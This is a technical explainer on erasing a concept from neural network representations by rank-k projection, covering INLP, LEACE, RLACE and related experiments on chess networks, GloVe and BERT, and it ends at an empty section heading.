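# Erasing a concept from a network's shared representation by rank-k projection

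## What it means to project a concept out of a representation

Concept erasure removes one chosen kind of information from a neural network's internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. It has two main uses. A developer who doesn't want hiring decisions to depend on an applicant's gender can try to delete gender from these vectors before the network makes its final decision. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model relies on parts of speech can delete them and measure how much worse the model gets. The simplest methods are linear. They assume the concept lies along a few directions in the space of internal vectors, and they remove every vector's component along those directions. *Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, introduced the best-known way to find the directions, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). INLP trains a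 linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions the classifier used, and repeats.

### One trunk, two heads

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is a convenient example because its network computes two outputs from a position, a probability for every legal move and a forecast of the result (win, draw or loss). Most of the computation is shared between them, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call the shared part of the network the trunk. A head is a smaller part that turns the trunk's result into one output, so Leela has a policy head for the moves and a value head for the forecast. In the version they describe, the trunk has 15 layers and represents a position as 64 vectors, one per square, with 1,024 numbers in each. The heads receive only the last layer's vectors.

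A concept is a labelled property of the input that the trunk may encode. One example is king safety, one of the chess concepts in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek. To test whether the trunk encodes it, a researcher could label several thousand positions as safe or unsafe for the king, run them through the network with its weights frozen, and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the label from the trunk's vectors. If a linear probe succeeds on new positions, the trunk carries the information in a form that can be read from a weighted sum of the vectors' entries.

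### The projector

Let x be one such vector, with d coordinates, and suppose that some method has already supplied k directions to delete. Write them as the columns of a matrix U, each of length one and all at right angles to each other (an orthonormal basis, so that UᵀU = I). Then Uᵀx is a list of k numbers, the extent of x along each direction, and UUᵀx turns that list back into a vector, the part of x that lies inside the unwanted subspace. Subtracting it leaves

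Px = x − UUᵀx, or P = I − UUᵀ.

This P is the projector. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (P² = P), since the first application leaves nothing along the deleted directions. The erasure is called rank-k because the deleted part, I − P, has rank k; P itself has rank d − k. Any orthonormal basis for the same subspace gives the same P, so a single column of U need not mean anything by itself. The weight vectors of a trained probe are rarely orthogonal, so they need orthonormalising before they go into the formula.

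For an example with three coordinates and k = 1, take x = (3, 4, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The extent of x along u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the part to delete is 5u = (3, 4, 0), which leaves Px = (0, 0, 2). P deletes only the direction u, which runs diagonally across the first two coordinates, and keeps the direction at right angles to it in the same plane. The first two coordinates therefore don't always become zero. The vector (4, 3, 2), for instance, has extent 4.8 along u and becomes (1.12, −0.84, 2).

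Because P = Pᵀ, this is an orthogonal projection: the part it removes is at right angles to everything it keeps. An oblique projection Q also deletes u and satisfies Q² = Q, but without the right angle. One example is Q = I − uvᵀ, for any vector v with vᵀu = 1. With v = (0.6, 0.8, −2), the same x gives vᵀx = 1 and Qx = x − u = (2.4, 3.2, 2). Adding any multiple of u to x leaves Qx unchanged, so Q has erased the original extent along u. Qx still has extent 4 along u, but this is a replacement computed from what survived, namely twice the third coordinate. If the extent along u tends to be about double the third coordinate across the data, the replacement is close to the original value and the edit is small. Here Q moves x by a distance of 1, and P moves it by 5.

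Whether an orthogonal or an oblique projection changes the data less depends on what the edit must achieve. Ravfogel and colleagues chose orthogonal projections, reasoning that they disturb distances least. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced Least-squares Concept Erasure, shows that an oblique projection generally changes the data less. If the goal is to make one given classifier output zero for every input, the edited vectors must all lie in that classifier's nullspace, and the orthogonal projection gives the nearest point there. To make the concept unpredictable for every linear classifier, the edit must make the class averages equal. This determines which directions the eraser must delete but not where the edited vectors end up, so an oblique projection can move them less.

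The size of k depends on the method as well as the concept. For a concept with two classes, removing the direction that joins the two class averages can be enough. INLP often removes many more directions, and *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) shows that its number of rounds can change while the smallest sufficient k stays fixed, so that number doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept has. In a *LEACE* experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT, twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17.

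### Zero or the average

P sets the extent along u to zero, a value the rest of the network may never have received in training. Suppose that every ordinary input has an extent close to 2 along u, with little variation. This component conveys almost nothing about the input, but the later weights may still depend on it as a constant offset, in which case removing it will damage the output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give this as their reason for not deleting directions outright. A researcher who saw the damage would wrongly conclude that the direction held important information.

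Their remedy is to move the component to its average instead of to zero. With μ for the mean vector over a dataset,

x′ = x + UUᵀ(μ − x) = Px + UUᵀμ.

If μ = (1.2, 1.6, 1), its component along u has length 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. Adding that component back in the worked example gives (0, 0, 2) + (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 2). The LEACE formula makes the same correction with a bias term that restores the mean.

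The added term is the same for every input, so a probe with its own intercept can extract exactly as much from x′ as from Px. The choice between zero and the mean therefore does not affect whether the concept is gone, but it may affect the output a good deal.

The mean is not always a safe value either. If a two-class concept puts half the inputs near 0 along u and half near 4, no real input lies at the average of 2. In a different experiment, Belrose and colleagues replaced the component with that of a second, randomly chosen input. The network does produce this value, though perhaps never together with the rest of x, and the edit is no longer a fixed map.

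### Projecting in front of a head

A linear head computes scores Wx + b. Because matrix multiplication is associative, W(Px) = (WP)x, so projecting the representation gives the same scores as leaving it alone and replacing the head's weights W with WP. For example, the row of weights w = (1, 0, 1) has extent 0.6 along u and becomes wP = (0.64, −0.48, 1). The original score for x = (3, 4, 2) is 5, and either change lowers it to 2. The drop of 3 is the product of the weights' extent along u, 0.6, and the input's, 5. If a linear head's weights have no extent along u, its scores therefore don't change, however well a probe can predict the concept from that direction. Mean replacement also adds a constant to the bias. Here the mean extent along u is 2, so the constant is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the score is 3.2.

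Real heads are usually more complicated. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind the current Leela network. Its value head averages the 64 square vectors, applies layer normalisation, multiplies by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies by another matrix to get three scores. The averaging is linear and causes no problem. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their spread, and both quantities change once P has removed something. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, it turns (3, 4, 2) into (0, 1.22, −1.22) and the projected vector (0, 0, 2) into (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). The third coordinate changes sign even though P did not alter it. The effect would be much milder with 1,024 coordinates, but multiplying the original normalised vector by WP would still not reproduce the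 edit.

In a head with a ReLU, the effect of deleting a component of x depends on the rest of x, whereas in a linear head it depends only on the deleted component. The deletion can switch a unit on, switch it off, or do nothing because the unit was already off by a wide margin. The policy head scores a move by multiplying a vector computed from the starting square with one computed from the destination, so the effect of deleting a direction from one square also depends on the contents of the other.

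If a nonlinear head begins with a linear map, P can be folded exactly into that map, but not through the layers after it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes an older Leela network whose value head begins with such a map, from 768 numbers to 32. A guarantee about linear classifiers does not extend to nonlinear heads, which may be able to compute the concept from traces that no weighted sum can detect.

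With two heads, we can also choose where to put P. It can go at the end of the trunk, where it changes the input used to compute both the move probabilities and the forecast, or in front of the value head alone, where it leaves the move probabilities unchanged.

### Routes around a single edit

When all 64 squares are edited at the end of the trunk, the heads receive only the edited representation. The network can more easily bypass an edit made earlier in the trunk or on fewer squares.

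Most modern networks have skip connections, so a layer adds an update F(h) to its input h, and the next layer receives h + F(h). Projecting only the update gives h + PF(h), and projecting only the input of F gives h + F(Ph). In both cases, the next layer still receives the unedited h, which contains the concept. Projecting the whole sum gives P(h + F(h)), so h is projected too.

Information about an erased concept can also survive at other positions. Leela and the language models discussed here are transformers, in which attention copies information between positions at every layer. Erasing king safety from the king's own square doesn't remove what other squares have already received. For this reason, when Belrose and colleagues test a direction by erasing it, they erase it at every position at once and then rerun the remaining layers.

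Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this spreading in image classifiers. They took images with a misleading cue, such as a water background behind a bird, and made matching images without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal states at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image and recorded what share of the cue's effect on the prediction this undid. In the early layers, the swap undid most of the effect. It still worked somewhat deeper in the network, although the cue's trace had begun to spread to other locations. In still deeper layers, the swap stopped working, but the cue continued to affect the prediction. The result is about location, because they swapped states in one region rather than projecting a subspace out of a whole layer. Even so, it suggests that when editing one site doesn't change the output, the network may still be using the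 concept.

Later layers can also bring the concept back. An eraser that removes all linear traces at layer 5 may leave nonlinear ones, which layer 6, a nonlinear function, can make linear again. *LEACE* also notes that an edit at one layer changes the distribution of vectors at every later layer, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited network may not fit when applied together. Its procedure, concept scrubbing, therefore fits the erasers in order. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, computes the next layer from the edited vectors, and repeats this for each later layer.

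### Is it gone, and did it matter?

An erasure experiment raises two separate questions: whether the concept is gone from the representation, and whether the output depended on it. Probes trained after the edit address the first, but only the heads' behaviour can settle the second. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two. A linear probe could tell from BERT's vectors whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting that information from the last layer left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at about 94%. The paper suggests that any processing that needed the phrase boundaries may have happened in an earlier layer.

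After the projection, researchers can test whether a new probe still finds the concept and whether the network's output changes, but either result gives only limited information about the other. If the probe still finds the concept and the output does not change, the experiment has not tested the network without the concept. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the concept, the loss of other information in the deleted directions, or just the size of the edit, so researchers compare the change with the one caused by deleting k random directions.

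The choice of output measure also matters. Sandmann and colleagues studied chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers arrive at the winning move and its last layers override it. The trunk still contained information about the winning line, and disrupting that information lowered the probability of the winning move. A count of changed moves would have missed this effect, because the winning move was not the network's first choice to begin with. Even when deleting a concept shows that a network uses it, the deletion does not show how. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model of such an experiment needs only a binary variable for whether the concept was erased, with no variable for the values the concept can take.

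## The INLP procedure and its first tests

Before INLP, researchers deleted directions from word vectors, but they picked the directions by hand. A word vector, or word embedding, is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They used the main direction of variation among the ten differences (the first principal component) as the gender direction. They then deleted the component along this direction from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the rest to length one. Finally, they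 adjusted the gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally far from both members, which made "babysit" as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the neutral words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before the edit, and tried to recover each word's leaning from its edited vector. Clustering 1,000 of these words into two groups, without using labels, matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM, with an RBF kernel) trained on 1,000 words classified 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. The edit had barely changed the distances among the neutral words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The gender direction measured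 a word's leaning well, but other parts of the vector also contained that information.

Both authors then worked with Ravfogel on INLP. It keeps the projection but finds the directions with a classifier trained on labelled examples instead of using the list of word pairs.

### The steps

INLP starts with a set of vectors and a concept label for each.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept. For a concept with two classes, the probe has one weight vector, w₁.
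2. Project all the vectors onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors whose product with w₁ is zero. The projector is P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ/‖w₁‖².
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and delete its direction, w₂, as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does about as well on held-out data as always guessing the most common label. The output is one matrix P that performs all the deletions together.

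After step 2, the first probe gives every input the same score. A different probe may still succeed, because the concept often affects several directions and one probe rarely captures all of its effect. Suppose the average vectors of two classes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each coordinate has independent noise, with twice the variance in the second. The best linear probe gives the second coordinate half as much weight as the first, so its direction is (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) at length one. The projection keeps only the perpendicular direction, (−0.45, 0.89), and the class averages are still 0.89 apart along it. A second probe can therefore beat chance, but deleting its direction too removes the whole plane. Deleting the direction (1, 1) instead would have made the averages equal in one step.

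The original experiments mostly used linear SVMs, which have a further weakness. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that an SVM places its boundary in the widest gap between the classes. If the classes are separable, the SVM's direction depends only on the points nearest the boundary. Removing that direction ensures that no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but it may leave most of the other points easy to classify.

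Under the stopping rule in step 4, linear guardedness means that no linear classifier is more accurate than a constant guess. This can be a weak requirement when one class is much more common. Suppose 10% of examples have the concept, and a probe can sort the examples into a large group where the rate is 5% and a small group where it is 30%. The best guess is "no" in both groups, so the probe is no more accurate than a constant guess even though it has found information about the concept. A rule based on the probe's loss, which depends on its probabilities, would detect this information.

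### Why the deletions combine into one projection

In INLP, the product of the projections is itself a projection because each new probe's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Without this condition, a product of projections is not generally a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the directions are perpendicular for two-class probes with a convex loss, trained by gradient descent from a starting point of zero. Each training step adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. After the first projection, every training vector is perpendicular to w₁, so the new weights are too. A penalty on the squared length of the weights (L2 regularisation) also makes the directions perpendicular, whatever the starting point. A component along w₁ would increase the penalty without changing any prediction, so the best weights don't have one.

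With u₁ and u₂ for the two directions at length one,

(I − u₂u₂ᵀ)(I − u₁u₁ᵀ) = I − u₁u₁ᵀ − u₂u₂ᵀ + u₂(u₂ᵀu₁)u₁ᵀ.

The last term contains u₂ᵀu₁, which is zero. The remaining terms equal I − UUᵀ, where u₁ and u₂ are the columns of U, so two rounds are equivalent to a single rank-2 projection. The order of the factors doesn't matter, and the same argument extends to any number of rounds.

If the directions are not at right angles, a later deletion can partly undo an earlier one. Take u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and suppose the second probe's direction is (1, 0, 0). The first projection turns (4, 3, 2) into (1.12, −0.84, 2), and the second turns this into (0, −0.84, 2). The result has extent −0.67 along u₁, so the first probe partly works again. Rounding errors can cause the same problem on a smaller scale when a program multiplies dozens of projection matrices.

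The published implementation avoids the multiplication. For each probe i, it computes Rᵢ, the projection onto the space that the probe's weight vectors span (its row space). It then adds these matrices and finds the nullspace of the sum:

N(W₁) ∩ … ∩ N(Wₙ) = N(R₁ + … + Rₙ).

The left side is the set of vectors that none of the n probes responds to. The two sides are equal because xᵀ(R₁ + … + Rₙ)x = ‖R₁x‖² + … + ‖Rₙx‖², and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. The program builds P from this nullspace and applies it to the original vectors, so errors don't accumulate from round to round. The formula works even if the directions aren't perpendicular. In the example above, it would set the first two coordinates to zero, turning (4, 3, 2) into (0, 0, 2).

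Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that one round shrinks the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along the deleted direction. The vectors (3, 4, 2) and (4, 3, 2) have components 5 and 4.8 along u₁, so their distance can fall by at most 0.2; it falls from 1.414 to 1.4. The limit applies to a single direction, and losses can add up over hundreds of rounds.

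### From rounds to k

For a two-class concept, each round removes one direction, so k equals the number of rounds. A linear classifier for more classes usually has one weight vector per class, so a round removes up to as many directions as there are classes. It removes fewer if some of the weight vectors are linear combinations of the others. Elazar and colleagues plot BERT's accuracy against the number of INLP rounds, and they note that the same number of rounds deletes more dimensions for a concept with many classes. A larger effect on the output for such a concept may simply result from removing more dimensions.

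### What an INLP-style variant has to fix

Stating that an experiment used INLP does not fully specify the procedure. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) list the metric (the rule that determines which directions are at right angles), the probe, the regulariser, the numerical tolerance and the stopping rule as parts of what the procedure measures. Rescaling the coordinates before fitting also changes the metric, and therefore the deleted subspace.

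Each direction INLP removes depends on the probe and its regularisation. With a weak penalty and separable classes, an SVM's direction depends on the few points closest to the boundary between the classes. With a very strong penalty and classes of equal size, every point counts equally, and the direction approaches the line between the class averages. These two settings can give quite different values of k on the same data.

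A researcher can fix k in advance or stop when accuracy is close enough to chance. A fixed k makes edits of different concepts comparable in size, but it may leave some of the concept or delete far more than necessary. An accuracy rule adapts to the data but depends heavily on what counts as close. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran INLP on a three-class gender task, where chance is about 33%. Accuracy was 39.9% after six rounds and 34.9% after twelve, so a researcher who accepted the first figure would have deleted half as much.

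The data split matters because a linear probe with many coordinates and few examples can fit even random labels. If the stopping rule uses accuracy on the training vectors, the procedure may continue for many rounds after the real signal is gone. Using held-out examples avoids this, but once they have helped to choose k, they no longer give an independent estimate of what remains, so a third set is needed. For word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues set aside 30% of the words for testing and split the rest 70/30 between training and development.

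*Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) compared two ways of erasing several concepts, using grammatical properties such as tense, number and person in BERT's vectors. The first method projects after each property, so the next probes are fitted to edited vectors. The second fits all the erasers to the original vectors and projects once at the end. In English, the average F1 of linear probes (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 92.8 to 46.4 with the first method and to 64.2 with the second. The first method seems better on that measure, but it did more damage to word meaning. In a test of finding the word with an unrelated meaning in a set of four, accuracy was 77% with the original vectors, 41% after the first method and 89% after the second.

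### Gender in word vectors

The first experiment used the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, a popular set of 300-dimensional word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues ranked the words by their component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They labelled the 7,500 words at each end male-biased or female-biased and added 7,500 neutral words with a component close to zero. They then ran 35 rounds of INLP, using a three-class SVM to find the directions to remove. Each round removed up to three directions, so k could be as high as 105, about a third of the 300 dimensions.

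| Test on the GloVe vectors | Before INLP | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, male-biased or female-biased (accuracy) | 100% | 49.3% |
| Agreement between two clusters and gender (V-measure) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity (SimLex-999) | 0.373 | 0.489 |

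The fall from 100% to 49.3% means that the procedure worked as intended. The initial perfect score is less informative than it looks, because the labels came from a linear function of the vectors, which a linear classifier was bound to be able to recover.

Nonlinear classifiers gave conflicting results. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, while an SVM with an RBF kernel, which had revealed the earlier method's shortcomings, did no better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues would have concluded that nonlinear traces of gender were gone too if they had repeated only the SVM test.

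The neighbour test also found a strong correlation after the edit, 0.734, between a profession's original gender leaning and how many of its 100 nearest words had originally leaned towards one gender. Some of this correlation may not be gender information. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" is near other scientific words because of their subject, and it will count as male-biased if those words were male-biased before the edit.

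They also tested whether learned directions work better than hand-picked ones. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could still tell the two groups apart with 54.4% accuracy. When they instead deleted ten differences between gendered pairs, including woman and man, mother and father, and she and he, its accuracy was 80.7%. The hand-picked set included the direction that had defined the labels, so the classifier must have used other directions that correlate with it, as Gonen and Goldberg's results would lead one to expect. The size of INLP's advantage is less certain, because the paper treats ten rounds as ten directions, but if the probe had three classes, as in the main experiment, ten rounds could have removed up to 30.

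Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which shares several authors with the INLP paper, later corrected this by finding a single direction in the GloVe vectors whose removal was enough to prevent linear classifiers from predicting gender.

The rise in the SimLex-999 score puzzled Ravfogel and colleagues, since deleting dimensions can only lose information. They suggested that many words have a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this idea by deleting random directions, favoring those along which the vectors vary most. Thirty-five such deletions raised the score from 0.373 to 0.447 on average. Deleting the difference between the class averages and then 34 random directions raised it to 0.478, close to INLP's 0.489. Most of the improvement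 therefore came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender.

The extra rounds also affected unrelated words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 randomly chosen words before and after the edit. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours, while a single projection along the difference between the class averages changed eight. The neighbours of first names changed more. The nearest neighbours of "Sophia" were "Anna", "Lydia" and "Julia" before INLP, and "hagia", "antipolis" and "topkapi" afterwards, which come from the names of places and buildings.

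### Tweets and biographies

The remaining experiments tested whether INLP could make a classifier fairer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network on a task, froze everything except its last linear layer, and ran INLP on that layer's input vectors. They then retrained the layer on the projected vectors. If no linear function of those vectors predicts gender or race, the retrained layer cannot use either linearly.

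A concept can be linearly guarded in a whole dataset and still be easy to predict within part of it. For example, gender might be unpredictable across all biographies but predictable among nurses. Each round therefore trained its probe on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task, such as a single profession. The argument about right angles still holds because these examples have all gone through the earlier projections.

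The measure of bias was the difference between two groups in the share of cases the classifier gets right. If it recognises 80% of male surgeons and 65% of female surgeons, the difference for surgeons is 0.15.

In the first of these experiments, the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the concept to erase was whether the writer used African American English or Standard American English. The researchers varied how strongly dialect was correlated with sentiment. When both sentiment classes were split evenly between the dialects, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. In the most unequal condition, where 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

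Some of that loss was unavoidable. In a dataset with these proportions, a classifier given only the dialect could predict the sentiment correctly 80% of the time, so erasing dialect removes a cue that predicts the label. The number of rounds controlled the trade-off. For about the first 180 rounds in this condition, the gap shrank greatly with little loss of accuracy, and after that both fell more steeply. The authors describe their choice of stopping point as somewhat arbitrary.

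The more realistic experiment used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. The classifier predicted the profession from BERT's 768-dimensional last-layer vector for the whole text. INLP trained 300 two-class probes, so it could remove up to 300 directions. The root-mean-square gap across all professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

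The gap for a profession also correlated with the share of women in it, at 0.883 before INLP and 0.470 afterwards. So INLP roughly halved the bias on both measures but did not remove it. Preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for men and women, and Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that it does. On the page where they released their code and projected vectors, they ask practitioners not to treat the GloVe vectors as gender-neutral.

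The edit is easier to inspect directly in a simpler version of the biography classifier, which represents a text by its word counts. Since W(Px) = (WP)x, the researchers could multiply the original weights by P and see which words' weights changed most. "Ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" topped the list, as hoped, but some other words near the top had no obvious connection with gender. The researchers suspect that chance correlations in the data explain these words.

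### What retraining the last layer hides

The retraining makes sense if the aim is a usable classifier, because the old head's weights are adapted to the full vectors and may work poorly on projected ones. But the figures before and after INLP then come from different heads, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the old head relied on gender.

If the original head relied heavily on gender to recognise nurses, retraining after the edit could shift the weight to words about hospitals, and accuracy might hardly change. A head that ignored gender could still lose accuracy, because the 300 directions removed out of 768 probably contain information about professions too. The fall in accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% is compatible with either kind of head. The smaller gap also doesn't show how much of the change came from the projection and how much from the new weights.

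To test whether the original head used gender, a researcher would keep its weights fixed, insert P in front of it, and compare the resulting change in its predictions with the change caused by deleting 300 random directions instead. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report this comparison for the tweets or the biographies, and the GloVe tests have no output head to measure.

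## What can be proved about linear erasure

INLP stops when a newly trained probe does no better than a constant guess, but a linear model trained with another loss or penalty might still do better. A theorem in *LEACE* covers every linear predictor, and checking its condition requires no training.

### Equal averages

The theorem defines successful erasure by the loss of linear predictors. A linear predictor computes scores Wx + b, and a loss function turns the scores and the true label into a penalty. The theorem applies to every loss that is convex in the scores, including the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, the hinge loss of an SVM and squared error. A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if, for every such loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same scores whatever the input.

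*LEACE* proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. Every class has the same average vector, so E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for each class j.
3. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is zero. Its entries are Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ), where Zⱼ is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everything else.

Equal class averages imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality, under which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Within class j, the average loss is therefore at least the loss at the average score, W E[X | Z = j] + b. If the class averages are equal, this score is W E[X] + b in every class. A predictor that always outputs W E[X] + b then does at least as well as the original predictor, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

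For the converse, suppose that the averages of two classes differ by δ = E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]. Start with a logistic regression that always predicts the share p of inputs in class 1, and add c·βᵀx to its score. At c = 0 the loss changes at the rate −p(1 − p)βᵀδ, so a small positive c lowers the loss for any β with βᵀδ > 0. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind LEACE, proves in a blog post on the difference in means that every linear predictor that beats a constant satisfies βᵀδ > 0. Successful probes for a two-class concept may have very different weights, but they all depend on the direction δ, and deleting it leaves none of them better than a constant.

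The link between averages and covariances is a single line of algebra:

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class average equals the overall average in that coordinate.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. For example, if a representation has one coordinate, class 0 could always have the value 0, while class 1 has the value 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so the best logistic regression is a constant. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of inputs correctly if the classes are equally common. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count misclassifications, describe this sensitivity to outliers as the weakness of using means. They also propose using the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians. A class's Tukey median is a point chosen so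 that any hyperplane through it has many of the class's points on both sides. The guaranteed minimum number of errors is small, at 14 for two classes of 10,000 vectors with 768 coordinates, but no other single projection can guarantee much more in the worst case. Tukey medians are also hard to compute in so many dimensions, and the paper recommends means in practice.

A probe with small weights, for instance because of a strong penalty on their size, can have a high loss even when it classifies accurately. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 is never wrong, but its loss is 0.673, close to the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5 for two equally common classes. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) use such a case in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* to motivate a separate definition of guardedness based on accuracy.

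### The test for an eraser and the smallest k

An affine eraser maps x to Px + b. Covariance is linear, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The erasure is complete exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance matrix. This test works for any affine eraser, including the matrix INLP produces, and takes one matrix multiplication. The bias b does not affect the result.

The test also gives the smallest possible k. If PΣ_XZ = 0, then I − P leaves every column of Σ_XZ unchanged, so k, the rank of I − P, must be at least the rank of Σ_XZ. Deleting only the span of these columns achieves this minimum. With c classes, the labels Z₁ to Z_c add up to 1, so the columns add up to zero and at most c − 1 of them are linearly independent. A two-class concept therefore needs one direction, δ. With more classes, fewer than c − 1 directions can be enough. For example, if the averages for cold, mild and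 hot weather lie on a straight line, one direction is enough for all three. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't change this rank, but it can change the number of INLP rounds.

One published result seems to contradict the minimum. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, removed binary gender from GloVe word vectors with a method based on the cross-covariance matrix. Deleting one direction had no effect on a linear classifier's accuracy, but deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. The method probably didn't subtract the means. Its formula averages the products of vectors and labels and assumes both have mean zero. If they don't, and each class has its own label column, the matrix contains the two class averages rather than their deviations from the overall mean. Two averages usually span two directions, and the one with the larger singular value is mostly what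 the classes have in common. Deleting only that direction would leave the difference between the classes intact, which would explain the unchanged accuracy.

The minimum k is usually small because most concepts have few labels. A single number, such as an object's speed, also gives one column and hence k = 1, although for numerical concepts the *LEACE* guarantee covers only squared error. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) considers a much larger concept, the whole vector produced by another model. In its example the cross-covariance matrix is square and invertible, so PΣ_XZ = 0 only if P = 0. Complete erasure therefore deletes the entire representation, even though some of the covariances are small, because removing a faint correlation takes as many directions as removing a strong one.

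### Reading a concept and removing it

Among orthogonal projections of rank one, only the projection along δ passes the test for a two-class concept. Mean projection computes δ by subtracting one class average from the other, and for c classes it uses c − 1 such differences. Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), by Shao and colleagues, instead applies a singular value decomposition to Σ_XZ. This gives perpendicular directions in the representation, ordered by how strongly they vary with the labels, and SAL deletes the first k. If k equals the rank of Σ_XZ, SAL and mean projection delete the same subspace. With a smaller k, SAL leaves the weaker differences between classes in place. Both methods were introduced without a proof that they guard against all linear predictors, and the theorem later provided one.

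*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* introduced RLACE, which treats the choice of subspace as a game in which a linear predictor minimises its loss and an eraser, restricted to orthogonal projections of rank k, maximises it. For squared error and a single label, the paper solves the game exactly and shows that the best direction to delete is the covariance between the vectors and the label. It gives no formula for logistic regression. The difficulty is that the set of allowed erasers isn't convex, since the average of two projections is generally not a projection. RLACE enlarges the set to all symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace, alternates gradient steps between the two players, and moves the eraser back into the enlarged set after each of its steps.

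The later theorem gives the solution that this search approximates. An eraser can raise the loss at most to that of the best constant predictor, and it reaches that maximum only if Pδ = 0. For two classes and k = 1, any ideal solution of the logistic game is therefore mean projection, if the predictor has an intercept.

INLP deletes a different direction. With squared error, the first probe's weights are proportional to

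β = Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ,

where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the representation. The inverse makes the probe accurate, because it lets the probe give weight to a coordinate that contains no information about the concept but helps to cancel noise in another coordinate. Removing β destroys this particular combination. The noisy coordinate still differs between the classes on average, so a second probe can use it. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves from the difference between β and Σ_XZ that INLP can delete more directions than necessary.

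In a comment on the LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, Ravfogel explains that RLACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal. For some objectives, such as covariance with the label, the best direction for reading a concept is also the best one to remove. This is not true for classification. In the post's example, from the middle layers of GPT-2, a linear classifier could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After removing that classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90%. Removing one direction found by RLACE instead reduced accuracy to about 50%. The two directions were about 53 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.6).

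### Whiten, project, unwhiten

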